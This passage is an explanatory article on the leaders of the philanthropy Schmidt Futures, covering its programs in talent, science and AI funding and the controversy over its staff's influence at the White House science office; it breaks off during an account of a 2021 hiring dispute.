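# The leadership of Schmidt Futures: Eric Braverman, Tom Kalil and senior staff

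## What was Schmidt Futures, and what did Eric Braverman do as its chief executive?

Schmidt Futures was a philanthropic initiative that Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, and Wendy Schmidt founded in 2017. It paid for scientific research, fellowships, technology projects and searches for talented people, including some work on artificial intelligence. Eric Braverman ran it as founding chief executive until August 2023, and Tom Kalil was its chief innovation officer until May 2024. Kalil and some colleagues had earlier worked at the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy (OSTP), which advises the US president. In 2022 Politico and watchdog groups began asking how much influence a private donor's staff had at OSTP. In 2024 the Schmidts created Schmidt Sciences out of Schmidt Futures.

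### Founders, staff and a company instead of a charity

The Schmidts supplied the money, and the staff under Braverman designed the programs and ran them with outside partners. In *Schmidt Futures* (2020), a set of slides for a National Academies board, Stuart Feldman called the method "a risk transfer strategy". Government agencies find it hard to defend spending on an unknown 16-year-old or a speculative experiment, so a private donor, who can absorb a loss, funds them first. Governments or businesses can later pay to expand whatever works.

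Schmidt Futures was not a separate legal entity. In January 2023, it was an initiative of Futures Action Network LLC, a for-profit company, according to InfluenceWatch, a directory of advocacy groups that the conservative Capital Research Center publishes. Schmidt Futures got part of its funding from the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Fund for Strategic Innovation, a tax-exempt private foundation.

Other technology fortunes had taken the same route, most visibly when Mark Zuckerberg and Priscilla Chan chose an LLC for their giving in 2015. The law professor Dana Brakman Reiser, in *Disruptive Philanthropy*, pointed to the flexibility that donors gain. The differences from an ordinary private foundation are large, as an article in the Stanford Social Innovation Review explained:

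| | Private foundation | Philanthropy LLC |
|---|---|---|
| Stakes in companies | Generally at most 20% of voting stock | Any size, for any length of time |
| Lobbying and campaigns | None, on pain of tax penalties | Free to do both, under the usual disclosure rules |
| Yearly spending | At least 5% of assets | No minimum |
| Pay | Must be reasonable; a 21% tax applies above $1 million | Owners decide |
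| Public filings | Yearly return with leaders, top employees, pay and large donors | No such return |
| Taking the money back | Impossible | Owners may close the company and keep the assets |

An LLC has modest drawbacks. Gifts to it earn no charitable deduction, though careful tax planning can recover much of the value. It also cannot pay the salaries of federal staff, as The Washington Times (2022) noted about Schmidt Futures.

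It is hard to know how far the Schmidts used each of these freedoms, because the same legal form keeps the accounts private. They did intend to invest as well as give. Schmidt Ocean Institute's 2019 press release, *Eric and Wendy Schmidt Announce New $1 Billion Philanthropic Commitment*, lists "gifts, grants, investments and startup activity" among the tools of Schmidt Futures. The private foundation's share of the money can be traced through the returns it had to file. Futures Action Network did not have to file them, so outsiders could not look up what it paid Braverman or Kalil.

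The structure later changed. Schmidt Futures' later *Frequently asked questions* page lists a different company as the operator, Schmidt Futures Projects, LLC, which belongs to the private foundation. The organisation also said there that "diverse types of charitable and non-charitable capital" had funded its earlier activities.

### The senior staff

Most of the titles below come from Schmidt Futures' *Fact Sheet for Partners* (2022), which the organisation issued that April.

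- Eric Braverman, chief executive from the founding in 2017 to August 2023.
- Tom Kalil, chief innovation officer until May 2024.
- Stuart Feldman, chief scientist by January 2020, when he presented research programs ranging from postdoctoral fellowships to climate modelling.
- Elizabeth Young McNally, executive vice president, with "talent ventures" in her title by April 2022. When Schmidt Futures appointed her, it asked her to build teams across disciplines, with an early focus on internet connectivity, democratic competitiveness and scientific research. She had been an army officer and a speechwriter for General David Petraeus. She later became co-chief executive, according to Evidence Action's *Elizabeth Young McNally*.
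- Kumar Garg, vice president and managing director from August 2018 to May 2024, by the dates in The Org's *Kumar Garg*. He ran the Technology and Society portfolio and, according to Futures Forum on Learning's *Kumar Garg*, helped the other major programs extend their reach through partnerships.
- Cassie Crockett, vice president for the "talent engine", the programs that found and supported individuals. Her background, in SXSW EDU's *Cassie Crockett*, spans education, venture capital and law.
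- Wanjiru Kamau-Rutenberg, first executive director of Rise, the program for teenagers. She joined in April 2021, according to the African Leadership Institute's *Wanjiru Kamau-Rutenberg appointed to Rise as inaugural Executive Director*, having founded an organisation for women in African agricultural research. Mark German holds the post in Schmidt Futures' *Our people*, a later staff list.
- James Manyika, an adviser since 2019 and co-chair, with Eric Schmidt, of the AI2050 research program.
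- Fareed Zakaria, the CNN host, a senior adviser who helped design the International Strategy Forum and co-chaired it. The forum picks rising figures in geopolitics, technology and public leadership and pairs them with mentors. The fact sheet gives a total of 141 fellows from 37 nations.

Four people on this list, Braverman, McNally, Crockett and Manyika, had worked at the consultancy McKinsey & Company, and two, Kalil and Garg, had worked at OSTP. Manyika was also a senior vice president at Google by April 2022. Schmidt Futures maintained that Google had no role in it, which can be true even when a Google executive gives it advice.

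### Braverman's route to the Schmidts

Braverman worked at McKinsey from 1997 to 2013. According to his official biography at the Futures Forum on Learning, he co-founded the firm's government practice and counselled heads of state. In 2008 he advised Barack Obama's transition team on performance management. He also worked with the Clinton Foundation, the charity of the former president Bill Clinton and his family, on Haiti's recovery from the 2010 earthquake.

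In July 2013 the Clinton Foundation made Eric Braverman its chief executive. He replaced Bruce Lindsey, who had held the post since 2004 and remained above him as chairman of the board while Braverman reformed the organisation. When Braverman left, the Clintons credited him in the foundation's announcement with a better governance structure, closer coordination between its initiatives, stronger internal processes and more use of data to measure results. He also established a $250 million endowment, according to the Washington Examiner's *Braverman era at Clinton Foundation is over*.

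Braverman resigned from the Clinton Foundation in January 2015, after about 18 months. His public reason was that the foundation's programs now worked well together and that it was "the right time for a new leader". Politico's anonymous sources gave two other accounts. In one, quoted by the Washington Examiner, his exit "stemmed partly from a power struggle" among long-standing Clinton loyalists, and Lindsey and others took their worries about the reforms directly to Bill Clinton. In the other, reported in The NonProfit Times' *Braverman Out As CEO At Clinton Foundation*, he had been "struggling in recent months", and a change of leader was likely anyway before a Hillary Clinton presidential campaign.

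Neither account comes from a named witness. The second is hard to reconcile with the board's decision, about a month before he resigned, to extend his term through 2017. That makes the first somewhat more plausible but doesn't confirm it. Both could also be true, since a manager can be in a power struggle and also be having difficulty with the job.

Braverman then ran a company called Rex Group until the Schmidts hired him in January 2017. In a statement that Snopes reproduced, they named him president of the Eric and Wendy Schmidt Group, in charge of "all philanthropic and non-investment efforts". He directed the family office and joined the board of each active Schmidt philanthropy, while another executive continued to manage the investments. He was thus overseeing all the family's giving before Schmidt Futures took shape. His biography refers to him "creating" Schmidt Futures, though the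 organisation's materials call the Schmidts its founders. Both descriptions are probably fair, since the couple decided to start it and paid for it, and he built it.

### The argument for betting early

In a Fortune essay, *Genius doesn’t happen on its own, it needs networks and opportunities*, Braverman (2021) explained the thinking behind the talent programs. He argued that very few people become great alone. Marie Curie's father brought laboratory equipment home for her to experiment with, and a teacher, Helen Chesnutt, mentored the poet Langston Hughes and encouraged him to go to Columbia. Braverman wrote that for each such person, ten more "true originals" never get an opportunity because they seem too young, too inexperienced, too far away or too different, and everyone loses what they would have made or discovered. He proposed searching for talent early and worldwide, backing it heavily,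 and connecting the people found through networks.

He asked for a single searchable place to find every scholarship and award open to young people, and for better ways for outsiders to join or mentor a young person's project. He also wanted organisations to share their selection methods, since the usual ones miss perseverance, empathy and a sense of calling. Finally, he asked for more rigorous research on how exceptional people, working together, improve society.

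That last request is a fair admission, because the essay's evidence is weak. The ten-to-one ratio has no source, and stories about famous people who had mentors leave out everyone who had a mentor and did nothing remarkable. It's easy to agree that talented teenagers go unnoticed, but harder to accept that a contest can identify the 16-year-olds who will matter at 40, and that they would have achieved less without the prize.

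The founders shared the preference for people over projects. Eric Schmidt told Cheney (2019), in *Eric and Wendy Schmidt commit $1B to support young talent*, that the couple assembled people first and then followed the best of those people's ideas. Braverman turned that preference into programs with rules and staff.

### Rise

Rise was the main test of the argument. Schmidt Futures ran it with the Rhodes Trust, which runs the Rhodes Scholarships at Oxford. Rise looks for people aged 15 to 17 and promises them support for life. According to BASEF, a Canadian science fair, applicants in the first year had to introduce themselves through an app by 29 January 2021 and develop a project of their own, which could be art, research or a product, by 1 April. Up to 500 finalists would then be interviewed between May and July to test their motivation, problem-solving and teamwork.

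Sal Khan's nonprofit Hello World built the app and the Rhodes Trust administered the prize, according to EdSurge's *New Kind of Talent Contest, Part of $1B Effort By Former Google* (2021). Fellow applicants and experts reviewed the projects. Candidates also sat "formal assessments of brilliance", according to a press release on the website of the African group Education Matters. UWC's *Announcing the 2021 Rise Global Winners and the next application window* gives the length of the process as eight months. Kamau-Rutenberg arrived the month projects were due, so others at Schmidt Futures and its partners had already settled most of the first year's design.

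Braverman singled out the requirement that each applicant do something to help other people, which let reviewers judge conduct as well as grades. But teenagers who have jobs or look after younger siblings have less time for a project, and they are some of the people Rise most wanted to reach.

On 25 October 2021 Rise named 100 winners from 42 countries. Braverman put the number of applicants at 50,000, which gives a success rate of 0.2%, but that rate depends on what counts as an application. For the second year, Rise reported more than 120,000 "registrants", while MIT News' *Two first-year students named Rise Global Winners* (2022) gave just over 13,000 applicants for the same 100 places. The rate is below 0.1% on the first count and nearly 0.8% on the second. If the first year's 50,000 included people who opened the app and went no further, the contest was less selective than the 0.2% rate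 suggests.

Winners received a laptop or tablet, a place at a three-week summit, and the chance to apply for scholarships, grants and seed money later on. In Forbes' *Inside Google Billionaire Eric Schmidt’s $1 Billion Moonshot Plan*, the Schmidts said they did not really know what all this would cost. The $1 billion in the headline covered more than Rise. In November 2019 the couple committed it to finding and supporting talent through several of their organisations, including Schmidt Futures, the Schmidt Family Foundation and the Schmidt Ocean Institute. Rise was the "anchor" of that commitment. The announcement gave no split between the organisations and no end date, and Rise's *Schmidt Futures and Rhodes Trust Recognize 100 Promising Young People* (2023) still described the sum as running "across their philanthropic organizations and initiatives".

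Totals for the Schmidts' giving also differ. The couple said in 2019 that they had given more than $1 billion. In 2022, Forbes' *Why Billionaire Eric Schmidt Is Backing A High School Senior* put their lifetime giving at nearly $750 million. The two figures may measure different things, such as money put into a foundation and money that has reached a charity.

### Partnerships with other funders and with governments

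Braverman also represented Schmidt Futures in joint ventures. With Darren Walker, president of the Ford Foundation, he co-chaired the Families and Workers Fund, a five-year collaboration of more than 20 philanthropies. According to the fact sheet, the fund got emergency cash to 215,000 workers and families during the pandemic. It then turned to job programs and public benefits, with a focus on unemployment insurance.

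Braverman worked more closely with governments through the Quad Fellowship. The leaders of the Quad, a diplomatic grouping of Australia, India, Japan and the United States, announced the fellowship on 24 September 2021. According to a one-page summary from the Quad Fellowship, it would sponsor 100 master's and doctoral students from the four countries to study science, technology, engineering or mathematics in the United States. Schmidt Futures would operate the program in consultation with a non-governmental task force of academic, foreign policy and business figures. The four countries and the program's corporate partners nominated its advisory board.

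In May 2022 Joe Biden, Anthony Albanese, Narendra Modi and Fumio Kishida formally opened the fellowship at their summit in Tokyo. The four leaders met Braverman there and discussed how to continue the work across borders, according to the Australian Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet's *Quad STEM Fellowships*. That December the US national security adviser, Jake Sullivan, welcomed the first 100 fellows, 25 from each country, in *Statement by National Security Advisor Jake Sullivan Congratulating Inaugural Quad Fellows* (2022).

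Biden told the 2021 summit that "we're also launching a new Quad fellowship", and the Harvard T.H. Chan School of Public Health's *Quad Fellowship* page describes it as an initiative of the four governments, but staff at Schmidt Futures, a private donor, ran it day to day. The governments got a scholarship scheme without having to build an office for it, and Schmidt Futures got a president's public backing and a meeting for its chief executive that few foundations could arrange. The White House (2024) announced that by January 2024 the Institute of International Education, which also works on the State Department's Fulbright program, had taken over as the implementing partner, so the fellowship continued after Schmidt Futures stopped running it.

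### A prison statistic

Schmidt Futures told potential partners that its people, including its most junior recruits, produced large results. Those recruits joined through the Associate Product Manager program, which hired new university graduates with technical degrees for two years. They learned product skills in a first rotation at Schmidt Futures, then moved to outside organisations working on social problems, such as Recidiviz, a nonprofit that builds data tools for prison and parole agencies.

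In the 2022 fact sheet, Schmidt Futures listed among the program's highlights a 25% decrease in North Dakota's prison population "following an APM's work with Recidiviz". "Following" means only that the decrease came after the work. Schmidt Futures didn't say when the decline began, describe what the graduate built, or compare North Dakota with similar states. The pandemic is an obvious alternative explanation, since in 2020 courts slowed down and many states released prisoners early. Even if Recidiviz's tools sped up releases in North Dakota, the graduate was one contributor to those tools, and state officials still decided whom to release. The fact sheet is also inconsistent about how many people were involved, since its summary page has "Associate Product Managers" in the plural.

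Andrew Warren, Recidiviz's head of product, made a smaller claim in the same document, that the two graduates his organisation had hosted by then had made "meaningful, long-term impact to our work". He was in a position to judge this, and his statement is better evidence for the program than the prison figure.

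## Which science, technology and AI programs did Tom Kalil and other senior staff shape?

Tom Kalil usually started with a goal and then worked out which institutions had to act to reach it, whereas Braverman's talent programs selected people first, in the expectation that good ideas would follow. Kalil had worked this way for 16 years in the White House, under Bill Clinton and Barack Obama, before he joined Schmidt Futures in 2017.

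### Kalil in the White House and at Berkeley

Kalil learned policy work on the presidential campaigns of 1988 and 1992. He recalled in a Hear This Idea podcast interview, *Tom Kalil on Institutions for Innovation (with Matt Clancy)*, that the issues staff had to summarize subjects like steel or semiconductors in a page or two for the candidate and find experts who would advise for free. Under Clinton he designed the National Nanotechnology Initiative, a federal research effort on materials and devices built at close to molecular scale. *Tom Kalil*, a biography from the Federation of American Scientists, a Washington policy nonprofit, describes it as a $40 billion initiative. Kalil thinks the money was well spent, and cites an estimate that products using nanotechnology earned $67 billion to $83 billion in 2022. That is weak support, because companies would have earned some of that revenue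 without the federal program.

He also campaigned for the US government to pay for results by offering prizes. A book about the British Parliament's reward for measuring longitude at sea had persuaded him of this in the late 1990s. He helped DARPA, the defence research agency, get the legal power to offer prizes, and DARPA used it for races between self-driving cars. By Kalil's account, Google's co-founder Larry Page met the winning team of the second race at the finish line and soon recruited it, which led to the robotaxi company Waymo. Under Obama, as deputy director for policy at OSTP, Kalil worked with the Senate on a law that lets every federal agency offer prizes of up to $50 million.

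A prize lets an agency set a goal without having to guess which team will reach it. Kalil told Hear This Idea that the federal government has trillions of dollars in loan guarantees, which pay out when a company fails, but almost nothing that pays out when one succeeds. He conceded that government is bad at publicity, so the right inventor may never hear of a prize.

Between the two administrations, Kalil advised the chancellor of the University of California, Berkeley. He started Big Ideas, which gave students small sums for their own projects, and worked on a plan that assigned 20 faculty posts to research areas instead of departments. He found that a university's leaders could encourage professors to collaborate but had little power to give them orders.

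### Influence without authority

Kalil calls getting things done under those conditions "influence without authority". He argues that most people assume they can achieve only what their own budget and staff allow. He uses "policy entrepreneur" to mean someone who notices that the government is doing something it shouldn't, or failing to do something it should, and takes personal responsibility for changing that.

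During the Ebola outbreak that began in 2014, Kalil wanted emergency money for a DARPA program that aimed to cut the time needed to develop a drug for a new disease from years to months. The White House budget office told him on a Friday that every agency opposed the idea, but that he could have the money if they all agreed by Monday. He and the DARPA program manager, Dan Wattendorf, phoned the agencies until they did. Wattendorf had funded Moderna's work on infectious disease, and Kalil believes the company would otherwise have stayed focused on cancer. This account is Kalil's recollection, and the claim about Moderna is hard to check.

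In his August 2022 essay *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*, Kalil described agency as the sense that much of the status quo results from human choices and can change. "Shared agency" extends this sense to a group. An obstacle that one person thinks can change often looks fixed to others. A scientist who gives a proposal a 1% chance of success won't spend a month on it, but she might if Kalil can lay out believable steps that raise her estimate to 20%.

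But this works equally well for a bad idea, as Kalil accepts. He recommends James Scott's *Seeing Like a State*, a book about grand government schemes that failed. He also proposes that governments give small sums to new ideas, medium sums to evaluate the promising ones, and large sums only to those that pass rigorous tests.

Kalil has two tests for choosing a moonshot, meaning a very ambitious goal. People should react to the goal with "wow", and there should be a good answer to "why now?" He once made the case for a moonshot to a philanthropist interested in ALS, a fatal nerve disease. A single gene causes some forms of ALS, the CRISPR tool can now edit that gene, and pandemic funding had led to better ways to deliver such treatments into the body. Some dying patients were also willing to let researchers study their bodies, so the work could start in humans instead of mice. Kalil told her,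 without promising a cure, that something impossible five or ten years earlier might now be possible.

### The magic laptop

The thought experiment in Kalil's essay involves a laptop that makes any press release come true, provided that every organisation in it would plausibly be willing and able to do its part. At the White House he used a different version, in which the president offers to phone anyone and the visitor has to say whom to call and what to ask for. He invented this version because visitors kept telling him their field was important but had no answer when he asked what they wanted him to do.

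The BRAIN Initiative, the neuroscience program that Obama announced, makes a good worked example, since Kalil has described how he assembled it.

1. Write the headline. A group of researchers told Kalil it was time to do for neuroscience what the Human Genome Project had done for genetics.
2. Explain why it matters and why it is possible now. A release for BRAIN might point to new tools for recording and controlling neurons.
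3. List who does what. The heads of the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the National Science Foundation (NSF) and DARPA each commit their agency, the president announces the program, and Congress pays.
4. Check that each is willing. Kalil could not compel any of the three agency heads, so each needed a reason of their own, such as a presidential announcement for their field.
5. Check that each is able, and remove whatever stands in the way. Congress usually funds research one year at a time, which suits a long project badly. For the NIH part of BRAIN it provided ten years of money.
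6. Make it easy to say yes. Kalil advises people to draft the memo, order or budget text that the decision-maker would need.
7. Ask what evidence there is that these actions would achieve the goal, and what could go wrong.

All three agency heads agreed, and so did the president. The exercise is very good at exposing proposals that have no content. It is a weaker test of whether the science will work, because that depends almost entirely on the last step, and a proposal can get through the first six without it. The exercise also favours ideas that a few powerful people can settle among themselves.

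### From Innovation Fellow to Convergent Research

At Schmidt Futures, Kalil no longer had a president's authority behind him, but he could offer money and time to people with ideas. He did this partly through the Innovation Fellows program for people in mid-career. Its fellows included Lucia Coulter, who co-founded a charity against lead poisoning, and Gyude Moore, a former public works minister of Liberia. Schmidt Futures credited fellows' reforms with more than 7,000 extra organ transplants a year and said that 32,000 foster children "may be" placed in permanent homes through a pilot. It did not explain how it calculated either number.

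Adam Marblestone was the fellow who mattered most for Kalil's work. He had trained in physics at Yale and biophysics at Harvard, and had been chief strategy officer of Kernel, a brain-interface company. He was at the AI laboratory DeepMind when he told Kalil that he would devote the next stage of his career to a new kind of research institution. Kalil worked to get him a fellowship. The two then spent a year asking more than 100 scientists and engineers which bottleneck they would tackle if such an institution existed.

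Marblestone and the scientist Sam Rodriques published the blueprint in a 2020 policy memo, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *NSF Plans to Supercharge FRO-style Independent Labs*. In 2021 Marblestone and Anastasia Gamick founded Convergent Research to put it into practice, with support from Schmidt Futures. Marblestone is its chief executive and Kalil became its chair. So Marblestone and Rodriques came up with the idea, and Kalil found the money and the first audience for it.

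### What a focused research organization does

A focused research organization (FRO) is a nonprofit start-up that builds one tool, dataset or platform for a whole field and then closes or turns into something else. Existing institutions tend to neglect such work. *Focused Research Organizations* (Wu, 2023) explained that university careers reward publishable results over large team projects, and that companies can't profit from something everyone can use for free. Government pays for mid-sized projects, but mostly through grants to research centres. Kalil complains that 20 professors at three universities share such a grant, and each feels entitled to 5% of it.

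Focused research organizations usually have 10 to 30 full-time staff, cost $20 million to $50 million, and last three to seven years, according to Marblestone and Gamick's *Field Notes on Moving Focused Research Organizations Forward* (2025). Unlike a loose academic collaboration, each has a chief executive who directs the team.

Convergent finds projects by "roadmapping". Its staff ask researchers what they cannot do, and trace the answers to a missing capability that many later inventions would depend on. They then estimate who would use the result, and drop any project an ordinary lab or company could do. Early on, this process led them to Lean, software that checks mathematical proofs and has since become central to AI work on mathematics.

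Scientists rarely outline projects of this size unless they see a real chance of funding, so Convergent also runs open calls. One, with the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), drew nearly 100 applications, and five teams entered a six-month residency. Two FROs came out of it in April 2026: Meridial, with £14 million to track connections in living brains, and Echo Labs, with £7 million to measure and forecast the state of ecosystems (Convergent Research, 2026).

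### Two early examples

E11 Bio, which started in 2021, wants to make brain mapping a hundred times cheaper. Software that traces neurons through brain images often splits one cell into pieces or merges two into one, and people have to correct these errors. A recent map of only about 1,500 mouse neurons needed more than a million manual corrections. At that rate, mapping a whole mouse brain would cost tens of billions of dollars, according to Payne, Sheridan and colleagues (2025), in *E11 Bio Releases PRISM Technology for Self-Correcting Neuron Tracing*.

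Their method, PRISM, labels each neuron with a random combination of proteins. Researchers inject a mix of viruses, each of which makes a cell produce one of 18 recognisable proteins. Each neuron takes up a random subset of the viruses, so there are 262,143 possible labels. The team then swells the tissue fivefold so that an ordinary light microscope can resolve fine detail, and stains it in rounds to read the labels. In the pilot, 80% of cells had a unique label. Software could trace a neuron four times as far without error when it used the labels to find the boundaries between cells, and eight times as far when it also used them to rejoin broken pieces.

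That is a real advance, but the eightfold gain is over single-colour images of labelled neurons, not over the electron microscopy used for most large brain maps. The pilot also covered only 10 million cubic microns, roughly one fifty-thousandth of a mouse brain. Even if E11 Bio reaches its hundredfold target, a map of a full mouse brain would cost hundreds of millions of dollars.

Cultivarium, also from 2021, works on microbes that laboratories struggle to grow or engineer. Biologists mostly work on a few familiar species such as *E. coli*, but the enzyme behind the PCR test came from a heat-loving microbe in Yellowstone, as Asimov Press' *Inside the Laboratory for Extraordinary Microbes* pointed out. To engineer an unfamiliar species, a scientist first needs a plasmid, a small loop of DNA, that works inside it. Labs usually test plasmids one at a time, but Cultivarium (2025) released a kit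 called POSSUM that puts a whole library of them into a microbe at once and uses DNA sequencing to find which ones work.

Its online portal covers more than 170,000 microbes, according to Convergent Research's *Cultivarium*. In 2024 the health foundation Wellcome gave it a grant for work on fungi and archaea (Wellcome, *Foundational resources to advance genetic tractability for fungi and archaea*, 2024). The number of outside labs that now engineer species they couldn't before would be a better measure of success than the number of microbes the portal covers.

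### Results and doubts by 2026

By April 2026 Convergent had launched ten FROs in the United States and two in Britain. It had raised almost $400 million since 2021 from more than 30 individuals and institutions, including the Schmidts, according to Convergent Research's *About us*. That averages about $33 million per FRO, well within the planned range.

Marblestone told the Federation of American Scientists in December 2025 that FROs had improved the cost-performance of proteomics, the large-scale study of proteins, 27-fold. He said they had also published the largest map of which drugs act on which targets, and a global atlas of how efficiently the ocean would absorb carbon if people made it more alkaline. A few had become new nonprofits, and he expected the first major commercial spin-offs soon.

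The people who run the model supply nearly all of this evidence, though they are candid about the difficulties. Marblestone and Gamick reported that the fixed numerical milestones they had borrowed from DARPA worked badly, because nobody could predict the right ones years ahead. FROs now revise their near-term goals several times a year. This is sensible, but it makes it harder for a donor to tell a wise change of plan from a failure. Some founders also struggled to make quick decisions or manage growing teams, and FROs that needed more money midway found it hard to raise.

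Rodriques calls the model "still an experiment". It has not been compared with what the same money would have achieved in ordinary labs. A University of Glasgow project, *Focused Research Organisations*, aims to gather evidence for policymakers, but Convergent's UK arm is a partner in it.

Science|Business' *Focused research organisations* noted that early FROs also depended heavily on very rich donors such as Eric Schmidt. In December 2025 NSF announced a plan to spend up to $1 billion on independent research teams, a program it now calls X-Labs. By December 2026 NSF had named five topics, including quantum systems and AI for physical machines, and was still briefing possible applicants on the newest. It wants teams to produce platforms ready for private investment. FROs exist largely to make things that investors won't pay for, so even a large X-Labs program could leave much of that work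 unfunded.

### Feldman's side: climate models and scientific software

Stuart Feldman, the chief scientist, oversaw research organised as "virtual institutes", in which scientists stay at their universities and teams in several places share funding and engineering help.

The Virtual Earth System Research Institute funded climate modeling projects led by university scientists. Tapio Schneider of Caltech headed CliMA, which combines observations with models of physical processes, and Laure Zanna of New York University headed M2LInES, which uses machine learning to improve the physics in existing models. The 2022 fact sheet lists no staff director, so Feldman's role in running the institute day to day is uncertain.

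Schmidt Futures reported that the institute had produced more than 75 scientific papers and a thousandfold speed-up in Bayesian learning, a way of adjusting a model's uncertain settings to fit observations. Faster fitting lets researchers test many more settings, but it does not by itself make a forecast more accurate.

The Virtual Institute for Scientific Software, launched in 2022, placed full-time professional engineers at Cambridge, Georgia Tech, Johns Hopkins and the University of Washington to build research software that other scientists could reuse and maintain. Feldman's institute and Marblestone's focused research organisations (FROs) both addressed the lack of professional engineering at universities, but the FROs were new organisations built outside them.

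Mary Maxon, a former OSTP official, and Andrea Hodgson, who came from the National Academies, ran a program on the bioeconomy, the part of the economy that uses living things to make products. Their task force of scientists, investors and ethicists drew up a national strategy.

### The Plaintext Group

Elizabeth Young McNally, the executive vice president, spoke for the Plaintext Group, a small policy team inside Schmidt Futures. The group brought together technologists and policy specialists to explain technical subjects, including AI research, chip manufacturing and government modernisation, to officials. McNally argued that many policy problems are technical at their core, so the people who understand the technology should also learn policy.

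Plaintext also started projects. It worked with researchers at Carnegie Mellon University to help seed a pilot for a National Robotics Research Cloud, a set of university centres full of identical robots that scientists elsewhere could operate remotely. Robotics researchers lack a shared dataset as large as those that transformed AI for images and text, and standard robots in standard rooms could produce one.

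Plaintext described itself as nonpartisan, but it advised on issues where its funder, Eric Schmidt, already had strong public views. Schmidt had chaired the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence for three years, and in 2021 he launched another policy body, the Special Competitive Studies Project.

### AI2050

Kalil's published work on AI was mostly about its use as a scientific instrument. He has suggested that science agencies ask researchers which datasets could matter as much as the Protein Data Bank, the public archive of protein structures that made DeepMind's AlphaFold possible. Eric Schmidt and James Manyika conceived and co-chaired AI2050, the largest AI program at Schmidt Futures. Schmidt Futures credits neither Kalil nor Braverman in its account of the program's origins. AI2050 drew on *The Age of AI*, which Schmidt wrote with Henry Kissinger and Daniel Huttenlocher,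 and on an issue of the journal *Daedalus* that Manyika edited.

Manyika framed AI2050 around a question: if it is 2050 and AI has turned out to be hugely beneficial, what happened, and which problems did people solve to get there? The answers became the program's working list of "hard problems", which includes the safety and control of very capable AI, its economic effects and its governance. Like Kalil's laptop exercise, the question starts from success and works backwards, but it doesn't cover who would have to act.

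The Schmidts committed $125 million to AI2050 over five years, enough to pay for roughly three to six FROs. The program divided the money among individual researchers at different stages of their careers, for ambitious work that is hard to fund elsewhere. When Schmidt Futures introduced AI2050 to partners, it profiled Mira Murati, then a senior vice president at OpenAI, whose work included aligning AI systems with human intentions. Manyika was at Google, so people from two leading AI developers had ties to a fund for studying what AI might do to society. Schmidt Futures did not explain to partners how it would handle conflicts of interest.

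AI2050 continued after Schmidt Futures' reorganisation. As of 2026, Schmidt Sciences runs the fellowship, and the original five-year commitment is nearly over. Schmidt Sciences also has a $10 million program on the science of AI safety, which made its first awards in February 2025. The first recipients included the computer scientists Yoshua Bengio and Zico Kolter.

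## Did Schmidt Futures staff have undue influence on the White House science office?

Schmidt Futures had unusual access to OSTP in 2021 and helped pay two OSTP officials, but nobody has shown that the office changed a policy for Eric Schmidt's benefit. Press coverage often merges two separate matters. Tom Kalil advised OSTP as an unpaid consultant while Schmidt Futures still employed him, and Schmidt money helped pay other people's salaries at OSTP and elsewhere in the government. Kalil's case is the more direct conflict of interest, because the main federal conflict-of-interest law covers the finances of an official and an outside employer, but not those of a donor to that employer.

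### Kalil's four months as a consultant

Kalil knew OSTP well from the Obama years, and in 2021 he consulted for the office unpaid. Politico reported that he did so for four months while keeping his job at Schmidt Futures, and left the consulting role after ethics complaints. Alex Thompson, who wrote the story, summarised it in social media posts that Twitchy (2022), a conservative site, reproduced. Thompson dated the "ethical fights" over Kalil's role to the autumn of 2021.

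Kalil's advisory role would have been a conflict of interest even if Schmidt had owned no technology shares. His employer, Schmidt Futures, wanted governments to take over its successful projects, and he was advising OSTP, which helps set federal research priorities and could therefore help those projects get public money.

Schmidt Futures replied to Politico's story the same day in its *Statement on Science Funding* (2022), saying that its staff had "no authority to make any policy decisions" at OSTP. This is probably true, since consultants only advise the officials who make decisions. But Kalil specialised in influencing decisions he had no authority to make, so the reply doesn't settle much about him.

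Kalil does not seem to have published his own account of the four months, and no federal body is known to have decided whether he broke a rule. The Office of Government Ethics, which oversees ethics programs across the executive branch, inspected OSTP's program, covering January 2021 to August 2022. Its *Ethics Program Inspection Report* (2022) found that three of the seven "special government employees" on OSTP's advisory bodies had no ethics training in 2021, and that OSTP's annual ethics course gave too little attention to misuse of position. The inspectors named nobody and did not examine the Schmidt dispute, so their findings are evidence of weak safeguards at OSTP, not of anything Kalil did.

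### How Schmidt money reached federal salaries

OSTP has relied on borrowed staff for decades. Its own budget covered the equivalent of 26 full-time jobs in fiscal year 2022, according to Blevins and Roan (2023), in *The White House Office of Science and Technology Policy*, a Congressional Research Service report, but its staff list that October had 136 names. It makes up the difference with staff on loan from federal agencies, with fellows, and with outsiders who come under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act (IPA). Schmidt Futures' money reached officials through the IPA:

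1. The IPA, a law of 1970, lets a federal agency borrow someone temporarily from a state or local government, a university or certain nonprofits. The home organisation can pay the salary, the agency can pay it, or they can share it.
2. Commercial companies cannot sponsor anyone, which ruled out Schmidt Futures as an LLC.
3. Schmidt Futures gave money to the Day One Project, a program of the Federation of American Scientists (FAS). FAS is a nonprofit and can act as a sponsor.
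4. FAS paid the fellows out of pooled donations.
5. Each agency made its own appointments. It had to draw up an agreement on the goals of the assignment, pay, supervision and the conflict-of-interest laws that applied.

In a 2019 podcast, Kalil called the IPA "very underappreciated" and explained that for-profit companies could not use it, according to *Eric Schmidt's Expanding Influence Apparatus*, a December 2022 report by the watchdog group Tech Transparency Project.

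FAS launched the Day One Project in January 2020 to develop science policy proposals, and added a "Talent Hub" in 2021 to place fellows in government. The Tech Transparency Project found an article in the journal *Issues in Science and Technology* that credited Schmidt Futures, a donor, with having "led" the effort to establish the Day One Project. Kalil and his colleague Kumar Garg spoke at the launch, and Kalil hosted an interview series, "Kalil's Corner", on the project's website.

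Schmidt Futures described itself as "just one of 20 organizations or initiatives" that paid into the Talent Hub. That count may be accurate, but it doesn't show how much Schmidt Futures contributed. Politico's second report, in December 2022, put Schmidt Futures' share of the Day One Project's funding at under 30%. Twenty equal donors would have given 5% each, so a share under 30% could still be several times the average.

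Politico also reported that Schmidt had helped to fund the salaries of more than two dozen officials across the Biden administration. If FAS spread its donations evenly, Schmidt's share of just under 30% would have covered the equivalent of seven or eight of those salaries.

### Marc Aidinoff's six weeks

The best-documented case involves Marc Aidinoff, a former adviser to Joe Biden. On 30 August 2021 Elaine Ho, who handled workforce matters at OSTP, wrote in an email that the Department of Energy "has secured Schmidt Futures as a funding source" for him. She added that Kei Koizumi, a colleague, had already contacted Kalil. Rachel Wallace, then OSTP's general counsel, replied that Kalil's involvement was "a significant conflict of interest, given his dual roles". She urged Ho to look for another way to hire Aidinoff.

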